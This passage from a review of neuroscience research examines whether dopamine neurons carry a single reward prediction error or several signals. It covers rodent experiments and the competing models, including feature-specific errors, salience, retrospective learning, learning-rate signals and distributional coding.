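The RPE is 0 throughout, while the two sensory errors start large and fade, much as the flavour signal did in the rats. Multiplying each sensory error by the worth of its state and adding the products gives the RPE. On the first trial this is (1 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 0. If the rat had just drunk its fill of chocolate milk, so that chocolate was worth only 0.2, the RPE on the first trial would be −0.2 + 1 = +0.8. The model keeps a single reward and value but makes the error signal a vector.

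It also lets value change as soon as the animal's needs change, because the forecasts remain correct and only R(x) changes. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that making a particular reward less attractive immediately reduces the dopamine response associated with it.

One weakness is that the two errors in the example cancel out, whereas the average firing of real dopamine neurons rises, so the model needs some asymmetry to explain the increase. Stalnaker and colleagues expect a new flavour's arrival to produce a much stronger signal than the old one's absence, but their experiment could not separate the two. It is also unclear how the brain would deliver each part of the vector to the synapses that need it.

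Human behaviour provides some independent support for the successor representation. In an experiment that Carvalho and colleagues review, people learned that one sequence of events ended in $10 and another in $1. The experimenters then swapped either the payments at the two endings or the paths that led to them, without showing people the starting points again. Someone using only a successor representation would adjust to the first change but not the second, because swapping the paths makes the stored forecasts from the starting points wrong. People adjusted to both, but did better when the payments changed. This suggests that they combine stored forecasts with a fuller model of how one event leads to another.

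### Learning that one sound follows another

A change of flavour still involves a reward, but the first part of the experiment in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) involved none. In this procedure, called sensory preconditioning, rats first heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D. Later, B led to food and D did not. Finally, the researchers played each sound without food. The rats checked the food port more during A than during C, although food had never directly followed either sound. They had evidently learned at the start that A leads to B.

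The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core and the dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats. At first, all four sounds produced similar peaks. The peaks shrank with repetition, perhaps only because the sounds became less novel. But the responses to B and D, which the preceding sounds predicted, shrank faster and further than the responses to A and C.

Two further experiments tested whether prediction was the cause. In five other rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, though the rats had heard these sounds many times. In six more rats, they kept the order but swapped the second sounds, so that A led to D and C led to B. Dopamine rose again, which means the rats had learned which sound to expect, not just that some sound would follow. This response took up to three seconds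 to develop, and Costa and colleagues suggest that the brain needed time to tell the swapped sound from the expected one.

At the same recording sites, dopamine followed the usual RPE pattern once food was involved. The response moved from the food to sound B as the rats learned, although the effect was weaker in the dorsomedial striatum. A single site can therefore show both kinds of error. The first-stage responses are hard to explain with a theory that only divides an ordinary RPE among different neurons, because that stage involved no reward.

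The dopamine response to A shrank as A came to predict another sound. Costa and colleagues use this result to answer a possible defence of the RPE, that new sounds have value to a rat because they could be informative. If they did, the response to A should have grown, as the response to B did when B came to predict food. Their final test gave mixed results. The rats behaved as though A was more promising than C, but the dopamine response to both was the same, whereas an earlier recording of individual neurons had found more firing to A. Still, switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the accumbens response only to A, which suggests that this response depended on an inference about food.

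The recordings don't show that these signals cause learning. An earlier optogenetic experiment by Sharpe and colleagues found that brief dopamine activity was necessary and sufficient for this type of learning, but dopamine might only have permitted learning without determining what was learned. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) provides related evidence. The researchers presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. Animals normally learn several things about such a cue, but they didn't when the researchers inhibited VTA dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue. Control tests suggested that the cue had not become unpleasant or less noticeable.

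The review *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes monkeys that usually received either one or three drops of juice, with equal probability, and very occasionally two. Two drops was surprising but equal to the average, so its RPE was 0. The researchers found a signal for this surprise in the lateral prefrontal cortex but not in the striatum or VTA. Dopamine neurons may respond to some neutral surprises and not others, and it may matter that the monkeys were surprised by an amount, whereas the rats were surprised by a flavour or a sound.

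### Perceived salience

Other researchers still think dopamine carries a single signal, but not an RPE. Kutlu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived salience, which grows with an event's intensity, novelty and unexpectedness, whether the event is good or bad. They recorded dopamine in mice during tasks with pleasant and unpleasant outcomes, and it fitted an RPE in only some of the tasks. *Distinct subcircuits within the mesolimbic dopamine system encode the salience and valence* agrees that perceived salience explains responses to unpleasant events better than an RPE does.

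A follow-up by Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, examined the old puzzle of why an animal that hears a tone many times with no consequence later learns more slowly that the tone predicts something. This effect is called latent inhibition. In mice, new neutral cues caused dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, and the response fell to baseline as the cues became familiar. The decline correlated with how much slower later learning was. Raising or lowering the dopamine response to a cue during this early exposure changed how well the mice later learned about it.

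Plain TD learning has trouble explaining the optogenetic result. The error when a cue appears should change the value of whatever came before the cue, not the value of the cue itself. An artificial error might still affect the cue's value if it lasted long enough, but the natural response to a cue with no value should be 0.

Gershman (2017) had already tried to explain latent inhibition and sensory preconditioning with prediction-error theory. In this model, repetition makes the animal more certain that a tone predicts no reward, which lowers the tone's learning rate. The animal also tracks which cues occur together, so if A and B have often been paired, learning that B leads to food can raise the value of A even when A is absent. The model explains later behaviour well using a single reward prediction error. It doesn't explain why dopamine responses differed between predicted and unpredicted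 sounds in the first stage of Costa and colleagues' experiment, when both the reward and its predicted value should have been 0.

Salience theory can explain that distinction, because an unpredicted sound stands out more. But the brain must then compare the sound with a prediction, so this version of salience already contains a sensory prediction error. Costa and colleagues make the same point. *Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens Signals Salience of Auditory Deviance* (Iizuka, Yamaki and colleagues, 2026) links accumbens dopamine to the salience of an unrewarded sound that breaks a regular pattern, a case where salience and sensory prediction error are hard to separate.

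If dopamine signals only salience, it should rise for any striking event. Furuyama and colleagues found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens fell during loud noise in every animal they tested, though in some it rose briefly when the noise began. They propose that accumbens dopamine reflects the noise's unpleasantness as well as its salience. The fall counts against salience as a complete theory of accumbens dopamine, although the recordings may not all have come from the same part of the region.

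### Looking back for causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) make a more radical proposal in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency of causal relations"), an animal learns what tends to come before a reward, whereas in TD learning it learns what will follow a cue. Under this theory, dopamine marks an event as meaningful, and the animal then searches its memory for a possible cause.

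The animal still needs a forward prediction to guide its behaviour, and can get one from Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and the animal gets sugar water only after 10 of those tones. A tone came before every reward, so the first term on the right, the backward-looking probability, is 1. Multiplying it by 10/100, the ratio of rewards to tones, gives a 10 per cent chance that a tone leads to a reward. The theory also corrects for cues that are nearly always present. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, the model compares the strength of the memory of a cue at the time of reward with its usual strength at other times. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the difference of 0.5 suggests a link, while 0.8 at both times suggests none.

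The theory makes the unusual prediction that if rewards come half as often, the animal should learn twice as much from each one. This is because the animal must estimate every term in Bayes' rule over the same stretch of past time to apply the rule correctly. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports this kind of proportional change in learning per reward.

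Much of the dispute has been about contingency, or how far a reward depends on a cue. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, taught rats that two cues predicted different foods, then also gave one of the foods when neither cue was present. The rats became less responsive to the cue for that food but not to the other cue. The dopamine signals were also sensitive to which cue-food relationship had weakened.

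TD learning can explain at least part of this effect. The error at a cue is the value of the cue minus the value of the waiting period before it. If the cue is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, the error is 1. Free food raises the value of waiting. If that value rises to 0.6, the error at the cue falls to 0.4. To explain why only one of two cues loses its effect, the model must also track the type of food.

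Qian and colleagues defended TD learning with mouse experiments published in 2025. Extra rewards delivered without warning reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, but extra rewards that followed a different cue did not. Both kinds lower the proportion of rewards that the original cue precedes, so Qian and colleagues argued that the retrospective theory could not explain the difference. TD models could explain it if they represented the period between trials suitably. This condition limits how much the result favours TD learning, because a theorist can often choose the representation after seeing the data. Dudhabhate and Costa give a similar example. Dopamine climbs as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the classical model doesn't predict, but a TD model reproduces the climb if value rises increasingly steeply near the goal.

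In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied when an animal truly forgets. Mice learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time. The researchers then used different methods to stop the mice responding to A, stopped rewarding B, and later restored the original rule. If the memory of A had survived, the mice should have relearned quickly.

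| After the initial training | Relearning about A |
|---|---|
| A without reward, and no other trials | Fast |
| A without reward, mixed with rewarded B trials | Slow, and 40 per cent of the mice never relearned |
| The same mixture, with dopamine neurons inhibited after each reward | Fast |
| A without reward for five days, then only rewarded B trials | Slow |

The results fit the idea that a mouse updates its memory of A only when a reward arrives without A before it. The usual RPE explanation is that the animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop and keeps its old memory for the old context. Such a model can explain the first two rows of the table but has difficulty with the last, because those mice had the same experience of A without reward as the first group and so should have kept the memory. Rewards that came more than two days after the mice stopped responding to A seem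 to have erased it. A neural network trained on RPEs also failed to match the first two results. These findings are the strongest evidence for the retrospective theory, but they come from the laboratory that proposed it and do not directly address Qian and colleagues' result.

### A signal that sets the learning rate

The third rival is closer to the TD equations, in which the change after each trial is the learning rate times the error, ηδ. Dopamine usually stands for δ, but Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that it acts more like η. Dopamine would then set how much an animal changes its behaviour after a trial, and another signal would set the direction.

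The mice heard a tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended, whatever they did. Over several hundred trials, they got faster at collecting the water by licking in advance and reacting more quickly. In the researchers' model, the mouse learns from a performance error, which depends on whether it collected the water faster or slower than expected. It adjusts its policy directly, without first learning a value for the tone.

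In the main test, the researchers stimulated VTA dopamine neurons when the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. They did this in five mice only when the animal had licked in advance, and in six only when it had not. The mice stimulated after advance licking came to lick less before the water, although they should have licked more if dopamine is a reward error or simply strengthens recent behaviour. The mice stimulated after not licking came to lick more.

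The learning-rate model explains this because the performance error tended to be negative on trials with advance licking and positive on trials without it. Suppose the error after licking is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The tendency to lick then changes by −0.02, and doubling the rate makes the change −0.04. If the error on a trial without licking is +0.3, doubling the rate makes the tendency to lick increase by 0.06 instead of 0.03. In the researchers' simulations, each alternative they tried, including two TD models, produced a change in the wrong direction for at least one group of mice.

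The results depended on the strength of stimulation. When Coddington and colleagues repeated the experiment with much stronger, longer stimulation after advance licking, the mice licked more. The researchers also paired a flash of light with stimulation for five days. Dopamine neurons learned to respond to the light when stimulation was about 5.5 times the natural response (seven mice), but not when it was about 1.4 times (ten mice). To explain this, they had to assume that large amounts of dopamine also make the error more positive, which complicates their theory.

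The best evidence against a pure learning-rate signal comes from blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which stimulating dopamine neurons let rats learn about a cue when blocking would normally have prevented it. The prediction error in blocking is 0, so if the stimulation had only raised the learning rate, the rats should have learned nothing. Coddington and colleagues could reply that such stimulation was unnaturally strong. A blocking experiment with stimulation matched to a natural reward would be a fair test of the two theories.

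In both the retrospective and learning-rate theories, dopamine controls when or how much an animal learns. Jeong and colleagues describe this as an emerging agreement among the alternatives to the RPE. Neither theory requires more than one reward, and a signal that sets the learning rate doesn't have to represent a reward at all.

### Two components in different proportions

Many of these experiments recorded different regions in different animals, so some of the apparent variety could come from the same components mixed in different proportions. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, tested this by recording dopamine release in four regions of the same seven mice: the dorsal striatum, the lateral nucleus accumbens (also part of the striatum), the medial prefrontal cortex, and the basolateral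 amygdala, which is involved in emotional learning. They built on Schultz's two-component account, in which a response to an event's physical strength comes before the RPE.

The mice learned that a tone predicted water. They then received five outcomes: predicted water, unexpected water, no water after the tone, an unexpected air puff, or an air puff in place of the water. For each region, the researchers modelled the dopamine response as a weighted sum of physical intensity S and the RPE R:

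dopamine response = β_S × S + β_R × R

In a made-up example of how much one weight can matter, region 1 gives intensity and the RPE a weight of 0.5 each, while region 2 gives intensity 0.5 but the RPE only 0.1.

| Event | S | R | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected water | 0.2 | +1 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Missing water | 0 | −0.8 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Unexpected air puff | 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.45 |

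Regions 1 and 2 contain the same two signals, even though region 1 appears to specialise in reward and region 2 in unpleasant events. The real data had a similar pattern. Air puffs raised dopamine in all four regions, but less than water in the two striatal regions and more than water in the prefrontal cortex. The weight on intensity did not differ significantly between regions, while the weight on the RPE was larger in the striatum. The intensity component came about 50 milliseconds before the RPE component on average, and removing the information in either component made the model less accurate.

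The researchers also varied the amount of water from 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Dopamine rose with the amount in every region, but less consistently in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. It tended to follow the amount more closely in regions that had a larger RPE weight in the first experiment. In further recordings, the model also fitted dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the core of the nucleus accumbens and the olfactory tubercle, another part of the ventral striatum.

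Before any stimulus, dopamine varied randomly from trial to trial. It tended to rise and fall together in the two striatal regions, and also in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, but there was no such link between the two pairs. The brain may therefore send two partly independent dopamine signals, even if both contain the same components.

The model depends on some debatable assumptions. Bouchard and colleagues assumed that an air puff is physically stronger than a drop of water, without measuring the two on a common scale. Strong stimuli in their task also tended to have negative RPEs, which makes the effects of intensity and RPE harder to separate. The regional differences barely changed when they set the RPE for every air puff to 0, so the RPEs they assumed for air puffs matter little. A more serious problem is that dopamine rose in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala when expected water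 failed to arrive. Missing water has no physical intensity and a negative RPE, so a mixture of the two with positive weights should not produce a rise.

The two components could explain much of the variation between regions in how dopamine responds to simple events such as water, tones and air puffs. They even fit some of the evidence for a threat signal in the tail of the striatum, where dopamine rose with louder tones and stronger puffs but not with a bitter taste. They do not explain why dopamine there also rises when a mouse turns without hearing any sound, or why some dopamine axons become active when a mouse speeds up but do not respond to water.

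The model also cannot explain the neutral events described earlier in this section. Grape and tropical punch drinks had the same value and came in the same number of drops, and sound B was no louder when it came first than when it followed A. Both components should therefore have stayed the same, but dopamine changed. Bouchard and colleagues had trained their mice thoroughly to minimise novelty and surprise, so their experiment could not detect such responses. Adding a third component for surprise would explain why dopamine rises when a flavour or sound is unexpected, but not how Stalnaker and colleagues could tell from the neurons' activity which flavour had arrived, because that requires a separate error for each flavour.

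## Many error signals computed from one reward, 2019–2025

One way to get varied dopamine signals from a single reward is to mix physical intensity with a reward prediction error (RPE) in different proportions. Another is to compute several errors from that reward, each using different information. Interest in this second idea grew after researchers recorded hundreds of individual dopamine neurons during a task much more complex than waiting for a juice reward.

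### Dopamine neurons in a virtual maze

In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (2019), Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues had 20 mice run on a ball to move through a virtual T-shaped maze. White towers appeared briefly on both sides of the corridor, and a mouse got water if it turned at the end towards the side where more had appeared. The mice chose correctly about 78 per cent of the time. The researchers filmed calcium in 10 to 30 single neurons at once through a tiny lens above the ventral tegmental area (VTA). Unlike photometry, this method can show whether neighbouring cells differ.

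Of the 303 dopamine neurons recorded, 284 responded to at least one of six variables. The first five rows of the table cover when the mouse was running past the towers, and the last row covers the two seconds after the outcome.

| Variable | Neurons affected |
|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration or view angle | 137 (45%) |
| Reward on the previous trial | 95 (31%) |
| Position in the corridor | 91 (30%) |
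| Towers | 77 (25%) |
| Whether the coming choice would be correct | 69 (23%) |
| Reward or no reward | 232 (77%) |

The neurons differed greatly while the mouse was running. Most position-sensitive neurons became steadily more active along the corridor, but some became less active. Neurons that responded to towers often responded more to those on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. At the outcome, most neurons behaved alike and were more active when the mouse received water than when it did not. Schultz had noted the same contrast between varied activity during movement and a rather stereotyped response to prediction errors in earlier work.

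A clustering algorithm sorted the neurons into five groups. Each group responded most strongly to one variable during the run, and all five responded to reward. The groups tended to occupy different parts of the VTA. For example, the neurons most sensitive to movement lay further to the side and back. Because dopamine neurons in different places tend to project to different targets, each target might receive information about reward and only a few other variables.

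The response to water behaved like an RPE. It was larger after a difficult trial than after an easy one, and larger if the mouse had failed the previous trial. Both effects were small in a typical neuron. The neurons also shared activity that the task did not explain. The measured variables accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, and adding the activity of simultaneously recorded neurons raised this to about 51 per cent. Eshel and colleagues had found similar shared fluctuations in their smaller sample.

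Nathaniel Daw, a theorist on the team, had expected the ordinary reward prediction error (RPE) to explain the data, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*. The ordinary RPE explains why the neurons respond alike to water, but not why one neuron responds to a tower on the left and another to the mouse's speed.

### Dividing the error by feature

Rachel Lee, Daw and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, which they released as a preprint in 2022 and published in 2024. They started from the usual assumption that value is a weighted sum of the features of the situation, V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where φᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ its learned weight. In the ordinary model, every dopamine neuron receives the whole sum. In theirs, each neuron receives only one feature, or a few,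 together with an equal share of the reward. With N neurons and one feature each, the error in neuron i is a feature-specific RPE:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ,next − φᵢ,now)

Adding up all N errors gives the ordinary scalar RPE. The N shares of the reward add up to r, the terms wᵢφᵢ,next add up to V(next), and the terms wᵢφᵢ,now add up to V(now):

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N = r + γV(next) − V(now) = δ

Suppose a light with a weight of 0.6 and a tone with a weight of 0.4 come on together and go off as a reward of 1 arrives. Neuron 1 receives only the light, neuron 2 receives only the tone, and γ = 1.

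| Event | Error in neuron 1 | Error in neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and tone come on | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Both go off as the reward arrives | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 | 0 |
| Both go off and no reward arrives | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1 |
| A reward arrives without warning | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

In the second row, the animal gets exactly the reward it expected, so the scalar RPE is 0, but one neuron fires below its baseline and the other fires above it. Both responses are part of the same calculation about a single reward.

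The same arithmetic can produce responses to things that seem to have no value. Suppose a mouse in the corridor turns its view from left to right, which doesn't change its chance of getting water. If "facing left" and "facing right" each have a weight of 0.3, the error is −0.3 in the "facing left" neuron and +0.3 in the "facing right" neuron. Both neurons appear to encode view angle, and their errors cancel out. But water adds the same amount to every neuron's error, so they all respond to it alike.

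The model also fits the anatomy, since no dopamine neuron receives input from the whole brain. If each part of the striatum mainly influences the dopamine neurons that project back to it, those neurons will tend to receive input about the features that part represents.

Because nobody knows which features a mouse's brain uses in the maze, Lee and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on the tower task with an actor–critic method. The network received video images of the maze instead of variables chosen by the researchers, so it had to develop its own features. The researchers then calculated each feature's share of the RPE. Some shares varied with position, some with view angle and some with the towers, but all responded similarly to reward.

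The model can therefore produce the right kind of variety, but a purely sensory response to towers would look much the same. To tell the two apart, Lee and colleagues compared responses to confirming and disconfirming towers. If a mouse has seen four towers on the left and one on the right, another on the left raises the expected reward by making the correct choice clearer, while another on the right lowers it. A sensory neuron should respond equally to confirming and disconfirming towers on its preferred side, but a neuron carrying part of an RPE should usually respond more to confirming ones. The network showed this difference, and so, on average, did the tower-sensitive neurons that Engelhard and colleagues had recorded. These recordings had also inspired the model, so an experiment designed to test for the difference would be more convincing.

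### What would count against the model

The model requires the errors to add up to the scalar RPE, so it would count against the model if the total activity of the dopamine neurons reliably rose at events that left the expected reward unchanged. The model also ties each neuron's response to a learned weight. If a tower stopped predicting water, the response to it should fade, and a response that persisted indefinitely would have to come from something else.

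The equation gives every neuron a share of the reward r, but existing recordings show that Anxa1 axons and axons in the tail of the striatum hardly respond to water. The model could assign these neurons a smaller share, provided that the shares still added up to r, but critics object to this kind of adjustment. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory proposed the retrospective theory ANCCR, told The Transmitter that the RPE risks fitting everything, because a theorist can always find some input to the model that matches the data. Joshua Dudman, who favours the learning-rate theory, said that the feature-specific model fits the recordings only qualitatively. Both researchers have rival theories to defend, but the criticism is fair, because without an independent measurement of the features that reach each neuron, the model can be adjusted to fit many different results.

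*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about those features. Mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and earned sugar water by turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. The researchers recorded the activity of dopamine axons in three parts of the striatum throughout training. In all three, the response to a pattern grew as the mouse learned to use it, as expected of an RPE.

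The dorsomedial striatum was unusual because its dopamine axons responded to patterns on the opposite side before the mice had received any reward in the task. The response did not weaken over 25 presentations, so it was probably not just a reaction to novelty. Mice with stronger responses before training later became more sensitive to patterns on that side, but not on the other. Stimulating these axons when a pattern appeared on the opposite side improved the mice's choices there.

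The dorsomedial striatum receives visual input from the cortex, so the model predicts that its dopamine neurons should also carry visual features. The model less easily explains why they respond before any reward. If a pattern's weight starts at 0, its share of the error is 0 too. The brain would have to start with a positive weight, in effect an optimistic guess that patterns matter. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that such guesses make a new task easier to learn by initially favoring certain kinds of cue in each region. They also note that the signal might come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, in which case explaining it wouldn't require the feature-specific calculation.

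### Dopamine that leaves out some of the cues

In Lee and colleagues' model, the shares add up to the ordinary RPE, so the brain can still learn exactly as it would from a single signal. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) argue that the separate errors are not all added together, and that this changes what the animal learns.

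They used a similar wheel task and kept it at full difficulty from the first day. Of 40 mice, 30 reached at least 70 per cent accuracy, typically after 19 days. Some learned to respond to patterns on both sides, while others learned about only one side. For example, a mouse might choose right when it saw a pattern on the right and left otherwise. This works nearly as well, because a pattern not on the right must be on the left. On some trials no pattern appeared, and the researchers rewarded either choice at random. One-sided mice treated these trials just like those with a pattern on the side they ignored.

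A mouse's early habits predicted its strategy weeks later. A mouse that at first mostly chose right tended to learn about patterns on the right. This makes sense because it often chose right when the pattern was there, and so had many chances to connect the pattern with that choice.

The researchers measured dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum every day. In one-sided mice, dopamine rose in response to the pattern the mouse used and hardly rose in response to the other, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. The ordinary RPE does not predict this difference. Suppose, for example, that a mouse uses only the right-hand pattern and earns water on 80 per cent of trials of either kind.

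| Pattern | Water predicted from all useful cues | Error when water arrives | Water predicted from seen patterns alone | Error when water arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Left | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | +1 |

An RPE based on everything the mouse uses, including the absence of a pattern on the right, should be the same in both rows. The recordings looked more like the last column. Water produced a small response after the pattern the mouse used and a large one after the pattern it ignored, as though the water were unexpected. The mouse's behaviour showed that some part of its brain had a good prediction, but this dopamine signal did not reflect that prediction.

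If so, the mouse should learn something different from extra dopamine in this region than from extra water. The researchers stimulated dopamine axons in the dorsolateral striatum of five trained, one-sided mice just after wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate when the pattern they used appeared, but had no effect on trials with the other pattern or with none. In a similar experiment, water after wrong choices changed behaviour on all kinds of trial, especially those with the ignored pattern. In five other mice, inhibiting dopamine release in the region at random moments throughout training kept accuracy near 50 per cent. These mice still developed a side preference and became faster, so they could still move and learn some things.

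Stimulation and water are not perfectly comparable. Water can affect dopamine in many regions, whereas the light reached only one, so part of the difference could reflect where the dopamine was released rather than how the brain computed the error. Half a second of laser pulses might also release more dopamine than a drop of water does. The recordings are important because, without any stimulation, they show that the natural signal in this region ignores some of the cues the mouse relies on.

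### Why partial errors are more than a decomposition

Liebana and colleagues explain their results with a network with two pathways. The visual pathway carries the patterns, and the constant pathway carries what stays the same from trial to trial, such as the sound that tells the mouse to respond. Each pathway compares its own prediction with the whole reward. If the visual pathway predicts 0.7 and the constant pathway predicts 0.1, a reward of 1 produces an error of 0.3 in the visual pathway and 0.9 in the constant pathway.

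| Model | Visual pathway | Constant pathway | Sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-specific RPE | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Partial errors | 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 | 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 | +1.2 |

The total prediction is 0.8, so the ordinary RPE is +0.2. Only the feature-specific errors, not the partial errors, add up to this RPE. If each pathway learned only from its own partial error, both would keep raising their predictions until each predicted the full reward, for a total of 2. Blocking would also fail between pathways. After one pathway had fully learned to predict juice, a new cue in the other would still produce an error of 1, and the animal would learn about it as if the first cue were not there.

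To prevent this, the network has an earlier layer of weights that learns from the total RPE. This layer, which stands for the cortex, controls how strongly each input reaches the striatum. Along a single path, the prediction is the product of the two weights, w₂w₁x, where x is 1 if the pattern is present, w₁ is the cortical weight and w₂ the weight between cortex and striatum. The change in w₂ depends on the strength of the input as well as on the error:

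Δw₂ = η × error × w₁x

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, w₂ grows by 0.08 if w₁ is 0.8, but by only 0.01 if w₁ is 0.1. This would explain why a one-sided mouse can keep ignoring a pattern even though the water that follows it produces a lot of dopamine. The cortex passes on so little about that pattern that the dopamine barely strengthens w₂.

The two layers also make learning uneven. At certain combinations of weights, called saddle points, the average change is 0 even though a better solution exists. Simulated learning slows near these points and then speeds up again. One saddle point corresponds to the one-sided strategy, and simulations that got stuck near earlier saddle points resembled the mice that never learned the task. Networks with only one layer of adjustable weights did not produce one-sided learners.

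A two-layer network trained only on the total RPE reproduced the mice's behaviour during learning equally well. It failed only in simulations of the stimulation and water experiments. The argument for partial errors therefore depends on the dopamine recordings and on ten optogenetic mice, not on how the other mice learned.

Results from the dorsomedial striatum also differed between laboratories. Liebana and colleagues found no response to patterns there in the first days of training, whereas Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found one before training began. The patterns may have been too faint in the first study, which used contrasts of 25 and 50 per cent, while the second used contrasts of up to 100 per cent.

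### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Neurons that receive the same cues can also compute separate errors if they learn different statistics of the reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, optimistic neurons learn more from good surprises than from bad ones and so come to predict more reward, while pessimistic neurons do the reverse.

Together, such estimates preserve information that the mean loses. For a spout that gives 1 unit of juice half the time and nothing otherwise, an optimistic neuron's estimate might settle at 0.75 and a pessimistic neuron's at 0.25. For a spout that always gives 0.5 units, both estimates settle at 0.5. The mean is the same for both spouts, but the brain could tell from the gap between the two estimates that the first spout is risky.

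Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for such differences in recordings from Eshel and colleagues' experiments, which had seemed to show a uniform signal. They measured each neuron's reversal point, the amount of water at which its response changed from a decrease to an increase. If all neurons had the same prediction, they should all have the same reversal point. But when mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. The differences in reversal point were also consistent, as estimates from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half with a correlation of 0.58.

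In the second experiment, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Compared with the average neuron, ten of 31 neurons had a response to the 50 per cent odour that was closer to their response to the 90 per cent odour, and nine had one that was closer to their response to the 10 per cent odour. Chance would produce about three such neurons in total. Dabney and colleagues also found optimistic and pessimistic responses among VTA neurons that probably supply the reward predictions. Dopamine neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors tended to have higher reversal points, as the theory requires.

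The same data could support both uniformity and diversity. The single curve that Eshel and colleagues fitted to all the neurons explained most of the variation in their responses but not all of it, so smaller, consistent differences could remain. Dabney and colleagues also left out the first 200 milliseconds after the water arrived, when every amount caused a burst. Including that burst would raise all the responses and make it harder to see which neurons later fell below their baseline.

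The idea came from AI, where distributional methods had greatly improved agents' performance on Atari games. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, suggest that predicting the whole range of rewards gives a neural network more information to learn from, so it forms better internal representations. The agents still maximised one score, and distributional learning changed only what they predicted about it.

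*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa et al., 2025) extended the theory from the amount of future reward to its timing, which is one more statistic of a single reward. Dopamine neurons in mice differed in their sensitivity to the amount of reward and in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards. The researchers could reconstruct an approximate map of the likely amounts and delays from less than half a second of the neurons' activity after a cue. The map's predictions about timing correlated with when the mice began to anticipate the reward.

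A neuron's optimism may also vary with its target. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that distributional coding is specialised according to which part of the striatum the neurons project to, and that single neurons combine reward with behavioural variables.

Liebana and colleagues point out that distributional coding does not explain the one-sided mice. When accuracy was equal, the two patterns led to nearly the same distribution of rewards, so each neuron, whether optimistic or pessimistic, should have responded the same way to both patterns. Distributional coding also does not obviously explain why some neurons respond to view angle or speed. Since these theories concern different sources of variety, both could be true of the same brain, which could have, for example, optimistic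 and pessimistic neurons for each group of features.

### An RPE that emerges in a model fly

Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, trained a network to learn well and then examined what its dopamine neurons were doing. In the theories above, researchers instead decide in advance how each neuron computes its error. The network models the mushroom body, the part of a fruit fly's brain that links odours with reward and punishment. The mushroom body has separate compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons. In real flies, these neurons respond to movement and novelty as well as to reward and punishment.

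Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's model had 200 neurons for odours, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 others that connected them. First, an optimisation program, which stood in for evolution and development, adjusted the connections that produce the dopamine signals. The program then fixed these connections, and the model had to learn about new odours using only a rule measured in real flies. Under this rule, a connection from an odour neuron weakens if the odour comes shortly before dopamine and strengthens if it comes shortly after.

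The program rewarded the network for approaching or avoiding odours correctly, and did not require any dopamine neuron to carry an RPE. The model still learned to associate odours with outcomes, to weaken an association when the outcome stopped, and to perform second-order conditioning, in which an odour gains value because it predicts another odour already paired with reward. The last two abilities are possible only if an existing prediction influences the teaching signal. Networks without feedback among the output and dopamine neurons could do neither.

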